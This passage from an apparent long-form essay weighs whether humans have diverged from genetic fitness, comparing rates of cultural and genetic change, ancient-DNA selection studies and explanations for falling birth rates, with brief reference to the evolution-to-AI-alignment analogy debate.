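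An older view holds that genes keep culture "on a leash". Some evidence for this comes from early stone tools, which hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because their makers' brains limited what they could pass on. Waring and Wood accept this, but say that the limit did not last.

Even if they are right that most human adaptation is now cultural, it need not raise individual fitness. They think culture mostly favours well-organised groups, sometimes at their members' expense. The first farmers were less healthy and less well fed than the foragers before them, yet farming states spread over most of the world because they were better organised and better armed. Competition between groups favours norms that help the group survive, and it could remove norms that leave a group with too few people to defend itself.

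Hanson has recently argued that competition between cultures has weakened, so their values now drift. When there were many small societies, one with harmful norms was likely to shrink or lose its land to its neighbours. Today there are far fewer separate cultures, and peace and wealth keep them going whatever their norms are. Contact between groups has a similar effect in a model by Borenstein and colleagues that Colleran describes. It spreads low-fertility preferences to communities that would not yet have adopted them in isolation. More contact leaves fewer groups with different norms to take over if low fertility turns out badly.

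Weaker selection can explain why a harmful norm survives, but not why so many cultures moved toward smaller families. Drift alone should have made families larger in some cultures and smaller in others. Colleran calls the worldwide fall in fertility one of the most striking cultural convergences in history. To explain this shared direction, Hanson would have to add another cause, such as people copying those with prestige or a shared change in economic conditions.

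### Is culture really inherited?

All of these models treat culture as something people inherit, roughly as they inherit genes. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that this is at best an idealisation. He uses the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

average w × change in average z = cov(w, z) + E(Δz)

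Here z is a trait, such as the number of children a person wants. In the cultural version, w is a person's cultural fitness, meaning how many learners they influence. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It is negative if the people who influence the most learners want fewer children. E(Δz) is the average difference between learners' traits and those of the people they learned from, with more weight given to people who have more learners. This term is usually close to zero for genes, which pass on almost unchanged, but it need not be for culture, because people forget, misunderstand and adjust what they learn.

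Family size could depend both on whom people copy and on how they change what they copy. Suppose the choice of whom to copy would, by itself, lower the average number of children people want by 0.3. If learners also want an average of 0.4 more children than the people they copy, perhaps because they enjoy being around babies, the average rises by 0.1, even though the most influential people want the smallest families. Nettle simulated a similar process with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Learners preferred singers with complicated songs, but they forgot some of the complications, and the songs kept getting simpler.

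Inherited drives are one source of such adjustments. They can push culture back towards fitness, but only to the extent that acting on them still raises fitness. A fondness for babies might have this effect, while a fondness for sex has a much weaker one once people have contraception.

Nettle's other objection is that influence often runs both ways. A couple deciding when to have a child may talk to their parents and friends for years, changing their own minds and other people's. Since nobody in these conversations is simply the ancestor or the descendant, there is no clear way to count anyone's cultural offspring. The small model above avoids this problem by allowing one meeting and at most one conversion in a lifetime, so its 25% threshold is an illustration, not something a researcher could look for in a survey. The basic mechanism works without this simplification, as long as people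 influence others besides their own children and those with the most influence tend to have fewer children. Nettle himself counts a trade-off between prestige and having children as a candidate explanation for small families.

### Predictions that differ from adaptive lag

If adaptive lag is the whole explanation, the gap between behaviour and fitness should close once surroundings stop changing. In the earlier worked example, selection closed half the gap in about 34 generations. In the conversion model, the gap remains even if the surroundings never change, as long as each new generation keeps converting.

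But selection would still act on who converts. Colleran mentions the Old Order Anabaptists, religious communities in the United States that often have large families and keep apart from the surrounding society. Suppose such a community raises five children for every four raised outside it and loses only one in ten of its children to the outside aim. While the community is small, its share of the population grows by about an eighth each generation. Its share would rise from 1% to 25% in about 33 generations and then level off at 50%, where the loss of children offsets the larger families. If no children left, the community would keep growing until it included nearly everyone. Kolk and colleagues found a similar result in a model where 80% of people preferred small families at the start. When children faithfully adopted their parents' preferences, large families eventually prevailed. Small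 families lasted only if children could acquire other preferences and if new ways of life that favoured small families kept appearing.

So both accounts allow the gap to narrow considerably over roughly a thousand years, and we could not easily tell them apart by waiting. They differ more clearly in what would close the gap sooner. If people have few children because they copy others who have few, then copying different people could raise the number within a generation, even if their genes and material surroundings stayed the same. Under adaptive lag, we would have no reason to expect such a rise.

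The accounts also differ on who should have fewer children first. Under adaptive lag, it should be the people who first meet the new conditions, such as reliable contraception, whatever their status. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* explains that cultural models generally predict that influential, high-status people will start and others will follow through social networks and the media. Rich and educated people often get new technology first, so a fall in fertility that begins among them fits both accounts.

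The shape of the spread doesn't settle the matter either. Many new habits spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of copying. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, point out that an influential model behind this inference defines learning from one's surroundings so broadly that it overlaps with learning from other people. Learning from one's surroundings might then produce the same curve. A better test would compare people who have the same income, schooling and access to contraception but know different people. If copying matters, those whose friends and neighbours have small families should have fewer children. Researchers would also have to rule out that people choose friends who want the same kind of life.

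## How fast culture and genes have changed

The worked examples of the moving-optimum model used invented speeds. Published comparisons of real cultural and biological change differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. In one, culture changes about as fast as animals evolve, and in another it changes about 100,000 times faster.

### Two brain updates a second

Pope gives the largest figure, about 100,000 cultural updates for each genetic one. He assumes that a brain changes slightly through learning at least twice a second and that a human generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person's brain therefore makes roughly 1.26 billion updates in a generation. Selection makes only one update in that time, a small shift in the mix of genes because some people have more children than others. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture,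 the equivalent of 126,000 updates survives, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the share passed on, which is assumed, not measured. A share of one part in ten million would make culture 126 times as fast as selection, while one part in a billion would make the two about equally fast.

The estimate also counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks an update is probably worth more, because brains learn more efficiently than evolution does. But selection can shift thousands of gene variants across a whole population in one generation, while a single brain update may only store a minor fact in one person's memory. There is no agreed way to convert between the two.

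The bigger problem for the argument from speed is that Pope counts information, which doesn't tell us how fast people's aims changed or how fast the best strength for any drive changed. A society that invents a thousand new puddings has learned a lot, but its members may like sweetness exactly as much as before. Counting information made sense for Pope's purpose, which was to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, as part of a wider case against comparing AI training with evolution.

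### Arrowheads, pots and pipe stems

A direct comparison needs one unit for both kinds of change. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used the darwin, a unit biologists apply to changes in body measurements. If the average of a trait goes from x₁ to x₂ over Δt million years, then, ignoring the direction of change:

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a million years. A type of knife whose blade gets 1% longer in a year is changing at about 10,000 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, it works equally well for farmhouses and finches' beaks.

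Perreault collected 573 cultural rates from archaeological studies, most of them North American. These rates measure changes in things such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies, from living and fossil populations, leaving out animals in laboratories or in places people had disturbed. The cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the biological ones 3,187, so culture changed only about one and a half times as fast.

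These averages are misleading, however, because a rate depends on the length of the interval measured. Suppose potters make their pots 10% thicker over ten years and then return to the old thickness over the next ten. The rate is about 9,500 darwins over the first decade but zero over the full twenty years. Because traits can reverse like this, and because they have practical limits (a pot can't keep thickening forever), rates tend to fall as the interval grows. Perreault found this pattern in artefacts as well as animals. Culture seems to have sped up partly because archaeologists often measure recent changes over shorter intervals than ancient ones.

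To correct for this, he fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two at the same interval. The last column of the table also corrects for generation time.

| Interval | Typical artefact (darwins) | Typical animal (darwins) | How many times faster culture is | How many times faster per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22,000 | 14,700 | 1.5 | about 35 |
| 1,000 years | 350 | 61 | 5.7 | about 42 |

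Over a thousand years, a typical artefact measurement changes by 42% and a typical animal measurement by 6%. But many of the fast-changing animals live for only a few months, so they go through many rounds of selection while a human grows up. Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation to compare culture with a species that breeds as slowly as ours. He assumed a human generation of 20 years and left out the fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. The factors of 35 and 42 follow from the line he fitted to those rates. They are rough, since the standard errors he reported for the line don't agree with its significance levels.

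Pope's figure is about 3,000 times larger. It would fall to 40 only if about one part in 30 million of what people learn entered culture. The two estimates are compatible, because people can learn an enormous amount without changing the length of their arrowheads. But only Perreault's is a measurement, and it doesn't support the idea that culture changes thousands of times faster than genes.

Perreault's figure may be too low. When the objects at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the residents took up new habits or new people moved in. He used only sequences that the original researchers thought were continuous, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes. Culture can also go largely unchanged for a long time. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used the same kind of tiny stone blades for more than 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths made swords by essentially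 the same steps for nearly 700. Perreault also warns that social norms and institutions may change at different speeds than tools. A change in how many children people want would be a change in norms, so his data could not show it.

### Songs, cars and moths

Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes a 2020 study by the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues, which found that modern culture does not change much faster than clay pots did. They analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power or the theme of grief over the decades. They compared these with animals that biologists had followed for many years in the hope of seeing evolution happen, including Darwin's finches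 and the scarlet tiger moth. On the whole, the cultural traits changed about as fast as the animals did.

The main reason is that cultural changes often reverse. Loud guitars, for example, go out of fashion, then come back once they sound fresh again. Leroi suggests that people like things to be a little new but mostly familiar, and that producers give them what they like.

Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reports Perreault's objection that the animals in the study have generations of about a year, so culture that keeps up with them is changing much faster than a species with human generations could. If change per generation stayed the same, a moth that took 25 years to breed would evolve 25 times more slowly. Songs and cars would then change about 25 times as fast as the moth, not far from the 35 to 42 times Perreault found for older artefacts.

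Leroi accepted that even the slowest of these cultural traits change faster than human biology. He defended his comparison by arguing that a song can inspire others within about a year, so songs have a generation time much like a moth's. His comparison is reasonable for studying how culture evolves, but Perreault's is the right one for the argument from speed, which is about whether human genes could keep up. Leroi's team also had no data on computers or mobile phones, and he expects that these change very fast.

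The result also depends on whether we count objects or their traits. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top of the charts each year rose from about a dozen to about 40 over three decades. Albums can replace one another faster while the qualities people enjoy in them change slowly. The slow change in qualities is more relevant to drives, since it suggests that people have been going through more and more products to satisfy fairly stable tastes.

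Culture doesn't change at a constant speed either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measured how much players' opening moves changed from year to year. The changes grew larger after the internet arrived, peaked briefly after the computer program AlphaGo beat a leading professional, and have since shrunk.

### How milk changed human genes

Human genes have also changed since people began farming. The best-known example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Young mammals make lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, and most stop making it after weaning. In Europe, many people came to carry a variant near the lactase gene that keeps them making the enzyme as adults.

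Biologists measure the strength of selection on a genetic variant by its selection coefficient, the proportional advantage it gives in leaving descendants. At 2%, carriers leave 102 children for every 100 that others leave. Published estimates for the European lactase variant range from under 2% to more than 10%. No single value fits the whole period, because the advantage changed. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, infer strong selection until about 100 generations ago, followed by a decline to little or none today.

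In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks points out that selection favoured digesting milk in adulthood only where dairy animals were important in people's diet. Each generation taught the next to keep the animals, so the new diet lasted for thousands of years. A cultural change can cause a lasting gap between behaviour and fitness only if the change persists, but that also gives selection time to close the gap.

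Culture has sped up genetic evolution in other ways. Farming brought new foods and diseases, and more people meant more useful mutations. Hawks and his colleagues argued in 2007 that selection had changed human genes about ten times as fast over the last 40,000 years as over the longer course of human evolution.

The lactase variant shows that selection can respond to a cultural change within a few thousand years. It doesn't show that selection changed a drive, because the variant affected what adults could digest, not what they wanted to drink.

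### Selection in ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons lets researchers track how common genetic variants were at different times. The largest study so far, from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026). It analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. A variant can become common without selection if a group that carried it moved in. So for each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict how common it was, after accounting for how everyone was related.

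They found 479 places in the genome, or loci, where selection had very probably pushed a variant steadily in one direction. Of these, 410 lie outside a dense cluster of immune genes known as HLA. The best earlier study had found 21. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%. They estimate that at least 3,800 loci were under such selection, most too weakly to identify individually.

In their model, the odds of a variant (its frequency divided by the frequency of the alternatives) grow each generation by about half the selection coefficient. With generations of 29 years, a variant carried by 10% of chromosomes would spread as follows:

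| Selection coefficient | Frequency after 8 generations (since about 1800) | Frequency after 345 generations (10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86%, the median | 10.3% | 33% |
| 2.0%, as for a variant linked to resistance to leprosy | 10.7% | 78% |
| 4.4%, as for a variant linked to coeliac disease | 11.7% | more than 99% |

Selection as strong as this study found could change a population a great deal in the time since farming began, but hardly at all since industrialisation.

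The coeliac variant also shows that selection can spread a badly suited gene, so such a gene isn't necessarily one that selection has been too slow to remove. People with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity, yet the variant rose from almost nothing to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, among people who ate wheat. Akbari and colleagues think exposure to disease drove the rise, so the variant apparently helped people in another way while making them less suited to bread.

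### Disputes over the method

The number of loci depends on where researchers draw the line between selection and chance. In this study, the typical test statistic was 4.75 times as large as it should have been by chance alone, so the usual threshold would have let in many false results. To find a better one, Akbari and colleagues compared their results with studies of living people. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait, until the rate levelled off at about five times normal. The researchers set their threshold where this happened because they assumed that nearly all signals beyond that point were real. Their simulations support this, but the method is indirect.

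Colbran and colleagues used a different method on 7,244 people from five world regions and found only 31 signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe. They report that the European scans rank loci in a similar order, and that the number of loci each scan lists depends mainly on its threshold. Their test would detect only about half the variants in Europe with a selection coefficient of 2%, and a smaller share of those with lower coefficients, so it would miss most of the loci on the longer list even if they were all real. But they consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify such weak selection.

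Akbari and colleagues tested 38 loci outside HLA that earlier scans had reported as under selection, and 20 did not pass. In most of these cases, the earlier studies had probably mistaken the mixing of populations for selection.

Hawks sees the new work as confirming his 2007 theory, but he criticises the work for assuming that selection on each variant stayed constant. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis, for instance, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. A search for steady trends can miss such cases, where the optimum seems to have moved one way and then back.

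Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of gene variants to steady selection in one direction. Most of the rest came from migration, chance and selection that varied over time. So a change in people's genes since the Stone Age does not, on its own, show that they adapted to anything.

### What the genes show about drives

To test the argument from speed on the sweet tooth, researchers would need to know how far the optimal strength of the taste had shifted and how far the genes behind it had followed. None of these studies measured either. The cultural studies are especially indirect evidence, because a change in arrowhead shape need not alter the level of hunger that maximizes fitness, and people can learn a great deal without wanting different things.

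Hundreds or thousands of genetic variants each have a very small effect on a trait such as appetite, so researchers add up their estimated effects into a polygenic score. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. One possible reason is that storing fat helped foragers survive food shortages but became harmful once people produced their own food. Some of the variants may work through appetite, but the score can't distinguish eating less from storing less fat.

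If the genes for a sweet tooth had changed at the same pace, they would have shifted by about a fortieth of a standard deviation since 1800. This pace is far slower than the one standard deviation in 25 generations that Laland and Brown quoted as typical of selection in other species. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because a polygenic score captures only part of a trait.

Selection seems to have affected the brain as well. Akbari and colleagues found no clear excess of individual variants related to behaviour or mental illness. But the polygenic score for schizophrenia fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the result disappeared only after they removed 825 loci. This suggests many tiny changes across the genome. If drives have a similar genetic basis, selection could have altered them since farming began without a conspicuous change in any single variant.

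These scores can be misleading. The score for smoking also fell over the 10,000 years, although nobody in Europe or the Near East had tobacco for nearly all of that time, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affect. Hawks adds that a score based on living people may predict traits poorly in ancient ones, because variants that people tend to inherit together today may not have been inherited together then. Migration can also make a score appear to change. The score for height seemed to change dramatically over time, but the change vanished when Akbari and colleagues corrected for how people were related.

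Even so, genetic change is slow enough to support the argument from speed for recent inventions such as cola and modern contraception, whether culture is 40 or 100,000 times as fast as selection. The argument is weaker for changes that came with farming. If a drive has harmed fitness for 10,000 years and is still as strong as ever, a difference in speed isn't enough to explain it. Selection against the drive must also have been weak, or the genetic variation needed to change it must have been missing.

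## Falling birth rates as a test of the argument

Sugar is a weak test of the argument from speed because nobody has measured how a sweet tooth affects the number of descendants people leave. Family size is a better test because researchers can count children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren directly, and because families have shrunk greatly in the same few generations in which cola and modern medicine appeared.

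### When and where families shrank

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes two stages. In the first, the average number of children per mother falls from typically more than five to fewer than three. Most European countries went through this stage between the later nineteenth century and about 1970. In the second, women delay their first child from age 25 or earlier to around 30, and the average often drops below two. Without immigration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman, called the replacement level, to keep its size.

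The first stage came at very different times in different places. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date it to the start of the nineteenth century in France and to 1880–1920 in most of the rest of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, fertility fell markedly between 1965 and 1985. Liu and Lummaa (2013) wrote that the African decline began only about three decades earlier.

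The United Nations, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, estimated the world average at 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, and nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, were below 1.4. Women can have far more children than this. In the early twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community, averaged almost 11.

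People had fewer children as they grew richer, which is odd biologically because animals generally breed more when food is plentiful. Liu and Lummaa trace biologists' interest in the subject to a 1986 paper by Vining, who pointed out that high-status families in modern societies were not using their extra resources to have more children.

### Do small families pay off later?

A small family does not necessarily lower fitness. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, explains that an organism breeding at the maximum possible rate would not succeed in the real world. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer than a neighbour that lays only four eggs. Similarly, two well-educated children might give a couple more grandchildren than five poor ones would. If that were generally true, modern couples would be close to maximising their fitness, and there would be no gap between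 drives and fitness for the argument from speed to explain.

The advantage would have to be large, though. If the five poor children had two children each, the two well-educated ones would need five each to match those ten grandchildren.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues looked for such an advantage in an earlier study, *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995). They used a representative sample of 7,107 men who lived in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993 to test whether some moderate number of children led to the most grandchildren. They found instead that men with more children had more grandchildren, even though children from large families got less education and earned less.

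The benefit of having few children might appear only after the grandchildren's generation. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and traced their families across four generations. The descendants of people who had few children were more successful socially and economically in every generation studied, especially if the family was already well off. But those descendants did not have more children than other people's descendants, so people who had few children ended up with fewer descendants in total, as the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) explains.

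Modern small families probably do lower fitness, and by a lot. Four generations in a peaceful country may be too few to rule out a long-run benefit, since perhaps a famine or a war comes every few centuries and mostly rich families survive it. But Colleran reports that researchers have modelled this kind of scenario and found it extremely difficult to identify conditions in which families who had few children, late, outlasted those who had many, early. She also knows of no evidence that small families ever convert their social advantage into a reproductive one.

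It is less clear that people maximised their fitness before the transition. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, studied three generations in pre-industrial Finland. Among landless families, each additional birth still added to the mother's fitness, but by a diminishing amount, because fewer of the children in large families survived and went on to reproduce. Families with land showed no such decline. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, a review of such evidence, concludes that large families often did put children's lives at risk before the transition, but rarely so much that having fewer would have left more survivors. The limits of the body may have restricted family size more than good judgement about how many children to have. The argument from speed assumes that behaviour used to serve fitness, and for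 family size that may be true mainly because people had less control over it.

### Contraception came late

The simplest explanation for small families is that people inherited a drive for sex, which led to children until contraception separated the two. This would be a clear case of adaptive lag, and it fits Yudkowsky's view that humans diverged from fitness late, as new technology arrived rapidly.

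The contraceptive pill can't have started the fall in birth rates, because it went on sale in 1960, about 160 years after French families began to shrink and several decades after fertility had fallen across Europe and North America. Couples in those earlier declines relied heavily on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, all of which are very old. The pill could have contributed to the later falls in poorer countries from 1965 and in rich countries that dropped below replacement at about the same time.

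Access to contraception also doesn't determine how many children people want. Colleran notes that in sub-Saharan Africa, women who use it often have more children than women who don't. Some couples use it to space births, which can help them raise a large family. She adds that the idea of fertility decline as adaptive lag is popular among evolutionary psychologists but makes few precise predictions, because almost no one has built a theoretical model of it.

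A weaker version survives, in which people have strong drives for sex and status but only a modest drive to have many children. These drives would have produced plenty of births as long as preventing them was difficult or unpleasant. To explain why people took the trouble to prevent births in 1800 or 1900, we need a reason they wanted fewer children.

### Putting more into each child

Kaplan and colleagues look for this reason in the way parents decide how much to invest in each child. They start with foragers, who take years to learn how to get food. Forager children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, and adults don't reach their peak at the hardest kinds of hunting and gathering until their mid-thirties. Kaplan and colleagues think this long learning period favoured parents who noticed how much people gained from skill in their surroundings and adjusted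 how long they supported their children.

Among foragers, almost all wealth is food, and a woman who is well fed and weans her baby early becomes fertile again sooner. A family that prospers therefore has more children without anyone planning it. Ovulation doesn't respond to money, so once people could store wealth as land or cash, a rich family could stay small.

Wage labour then raised the return on education, and parents responded by investing more in each child, as their psychology inclined them to. A couple with 300,000 dollars to spend on raising children can afford five at 60,000 dollars each, but only two at 150,000. Better medicine also encourages smaller families, because more children survive to the age when their education has to be paid for.

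Kaplan and colleagues add that many educated people end up with fewer children than they want. They spend their twenties studying, and they search longer for a partner because divorce is common and they expect to invest heavily in their children. By the time they are ready, their fertility has declined. If this is right, part of the fall below replacement comes from people misjudging how long they can wait rather than from a weaker wish for children.

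This is also an adaptive-lag account, but a different one from the account based on contraception. The inherited tendency to invest in skill served fitness when more skilled people got more food and so had more children. It no longer does, and Kaplan and colleagues say the fully developed wage economy has existed for only about 150 years, or some six generations. Their American data fitted many of their predictions, but they warn that the test wasn't definitive, because they did some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

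### Learning to want fewer

The third explanation is that people copied small families from each other, either from people with prestige or from a social circle that included fewer relatives than before. Newson and colleagues, who proposed the second version, tested one of its assumptions with role-play. The results suggested that people judge reproductive decisions partly by what would spread their own genes, which would make relatives more likely than others to encourage each other to have children. This supports one part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that living among fewer relatives lowered anyone's fertility, and Colleran points out that relatives' actual effects on family size vary a great deal between studies.

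The geography of the decline is better evidence for copying. Colleran reports that falling fertility has spread from more educated groups to neighbouring ones at lower and lower levels of development, especially where the neighbours share a language, religion or ethnic identity. If family size depended only on wages and schooling, fertility should start to fall at about the same level of development everywhere. People who can talk to each other easily seem to pass on the habit of having fewer children. But neighbours who share a language also tend to share schools, laws and jobs, so the pattern could still have an economic cause.

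The baby boom shows that family size can also rise quickly. American fertility rose from little more than two children per woman in the 1930s to about 3.7 in 1957, with essentially the same genes in the population. An explanation based on a fixed drive and reliable contraception would not predict this. The other two explanations could, because young couples were earning well and marrying early among friends who were doing the same.

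The most likely explanation combines these causes. Changes in work and schooling gave some people a reason to want fewer children, others with less reason copied them, and better contraception later made it easier for everyone to have the smaller families they wanted. Adaptive lag matters in the first step, because natural selection had no time to adjust how parents weigh their children's education against the number of children they have. Copying could have lowered fertility even if society had changed more slowly.

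### Is selection raising fertility again?

If genes influence how many children people have, selection should already be pushing fertility up. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) describes a University of Queensland study of 16,268 Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929. The researchers compared identical twins with fraternal ones, who share only about half of their varying genes. They attributed 24% of the variation in number of children and 16% of the variation in number of grandchildren to genes. The same genes appeared to affect both. This is more evidence against a delayed benefit from small families, because such a benefit would mean that some of the genes that led people to have fewer children also gave them more grandchildren.

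Studies that use DNA directly tend to find a smaller genetic influence. Tropf and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, attributed about 10% of the variation in how many children women have to common genetic variants.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a correction would take. If two of ten women have no children, three have one, three have two, one has three and one has four, they average 1.6 children. But bigger families contribute more of the sixteen children, so when each mother is counted once per child, the average is 2.5, which is 0.9 higher. If men vary in the same way, the next generation inherits a share of this difference equal to the heritability.

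| Heritability of family size | Rise in average per generation | Generations to go from 1.6 to 2.1 children | Generations to go from 1.6 to 6 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 5.6 | 49 |
| 24% | 0.22 | 2.3 | 20 |

If generations last 30 years and nothing else changes, fertility would return to replacement in roughly 70 to 170 years, which is very fast for evolution. Replacement fertility would still be below the level that maximizes fitness, since people in New Mexico and Uppsala who had more than two children left more descendants than those who had two. Reaching an average of six children would take 600 to 1,500 years, but this estimate is cruder because the variation between women would change along the way.

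Family size supports the argument from speed better than the sweet tooth does, because neither weak selection nor a lack of genetic variation seems to explain the gap. Selection on the number of children is about as strong as selection gets, and the twin and DNA studies both found genetic variation for it to act on. If selection had acted as fast as norms changed, it would probably have stopped much of the fall in birth rates.

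### What selection is favouring now

Two studies used polygenic scores to look for selection in living people's DNA. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) examined Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People whose genes predicted more education had fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that selection was lowering education by about a month and a half per generation, far less than schooling increased over the same period. He cautioned against projecting the estimate beyond one generation.

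Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, had much more data, including the reproductive histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher genetic scores for education tended to have fewer children and to have them later, particularly among women. This held even among people with the same amount of schooling, so the genes must affect fertility partly through something other than schooling. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only some of the relevant genes, Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast.

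At 0.01 per decade, the score would fall by one standard deviation in 1,000 years. The ancient-DNA score for body fat took about 10,000 years to change that much. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that selection can be fast by historical standards even in a population with modern medicine.

Neither study measured a drive for children. Selection seems to be acting on whatever inclines people towards long schooling and late parenthood, which might be curiosity, patience or ambition. It favours anything that leads to more children in present conditions, whether that is a stronger wish for children or a tendency to forget contraception.

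### How new norms undo the correction

*Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population*, a 2013 paper, used calculations like these to model how fertility responds to a change in the environment. In the model, a shock lowers fertility and selection then raises it again, even if genes explain only a little of the variation in fertility. Birth rates in many rich countries had recently been rising, and the paper proposed that this was the start of a broad return to fertility above replacement level.

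Fertility in most of those countries fell instead. In the United States, it fell from 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024. By the estimates in the table, selection would take two to six generations to offset that 17-year drop. The true drop may be smaller, because yearly figures dip when women postpone births they later have.

Collins and Page (2019) were more careful about timing in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. The UN's forecasts assume that fertility in countries past the demographic transition settles around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' fertility, and they forecast a higher world population than the UN did. So far, though, the UN has lowered its projection for 2100, from 11.2 billion people in the 2017 edition to 10.2 billion in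 the 2024 edition.

This doesn't mean that selection has stopped. Selection can be raising the average number of children by a fifth of a child per generation while later marriage, more expensive housing or new ideas of a good life lower it by half a child. The birth rate would then fall overall, hiding the effect of selection.

New norms can also change which genes affect fertility. Before people could easily prevent births, a strong sex drive probably led to more children, so selection would have favoured it. Once contraception is reliable, the drive has much less effect on family size, so past selection for it does little to raise fertility. Likewise, genes that keep people studying until 30 lower fertility only where students find it hard to have children. If universities made parenthood easy, those genes might stop affecting fertility, and selection would have to start over on other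 genes.

In the model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, small families last only while new ways of life that favour them keep appearing. They note that parents and children have become more alike in family size over time. That should speed up the return to large families, whether children get the preference from genes or from upbringing. The outcome depends on how often new ways of life appear compared with how fast large families become more common.

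The speed of cultural change therefore affects how long low fertility lasts, even if low fertility first spread because people copied one another rather than because culture changed quickly. After a single change in norms, however sudden, selection would have time to catch up within a couple of centuries. But if norms kept shifting toward lower fertility, each time before selection had caught up with the last change, fertility could stay low indefinitely. We can't predict from genetics whether norms will keep shifting that way.

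### Have humans really parted from fitness?

Some writers deny that there is a gap to explain. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans are an enormous evolutionary success by any reasonable measure. Using something like the number of copies of a species' genes, he scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. If intelligence tended to break the link between a species' drives and reproduction, he would expect to find traces of intelligent species that died out because they stopped having children. He also suggests that evolution has a backup. Some people consciously want to continue their bloodline, as much of the old nobility did, and genes for that wish would spread if the other drives failed.

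Critics replied in comments on the essay that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large populations. One imagined a gene that slightly raises its carriers' number of offspring but lowers everyone's a little for each copy in the population. That gene would spread until everybody had it, even if the species shrank or died out as a result. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, so the details of the measure don't affect his conclusion.

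His evidence counts against the idea that intelligence quickly kills off a species. But, like Laland and Brown's argument from population growth, it doesn't show that people leave as many descendants as they could. Most of the growth since 1800 came from falling death rates, and it is slowing. The UN's 2024 forecast has world population peaking in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Cannell's fallback argument is more relevant. It amounts to the correction by selection that the twin studies make plausible, and that correction is subject to the same delay.

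The AI researcher Katja Grace argues that humans may be doing extremely well under a broader definition of success. She counts natural selection as favouring whatever comes to exist and keeps existing, whether genes, ideas or rocks at the bottom of a mountain, and humans could one day spread to other galaxies. But this definition covers survival in general rather than genetic fitness. If ideas and tools count as well as genes, a childless inventor is a success too, and falling birth rates are no longer evidence either way.

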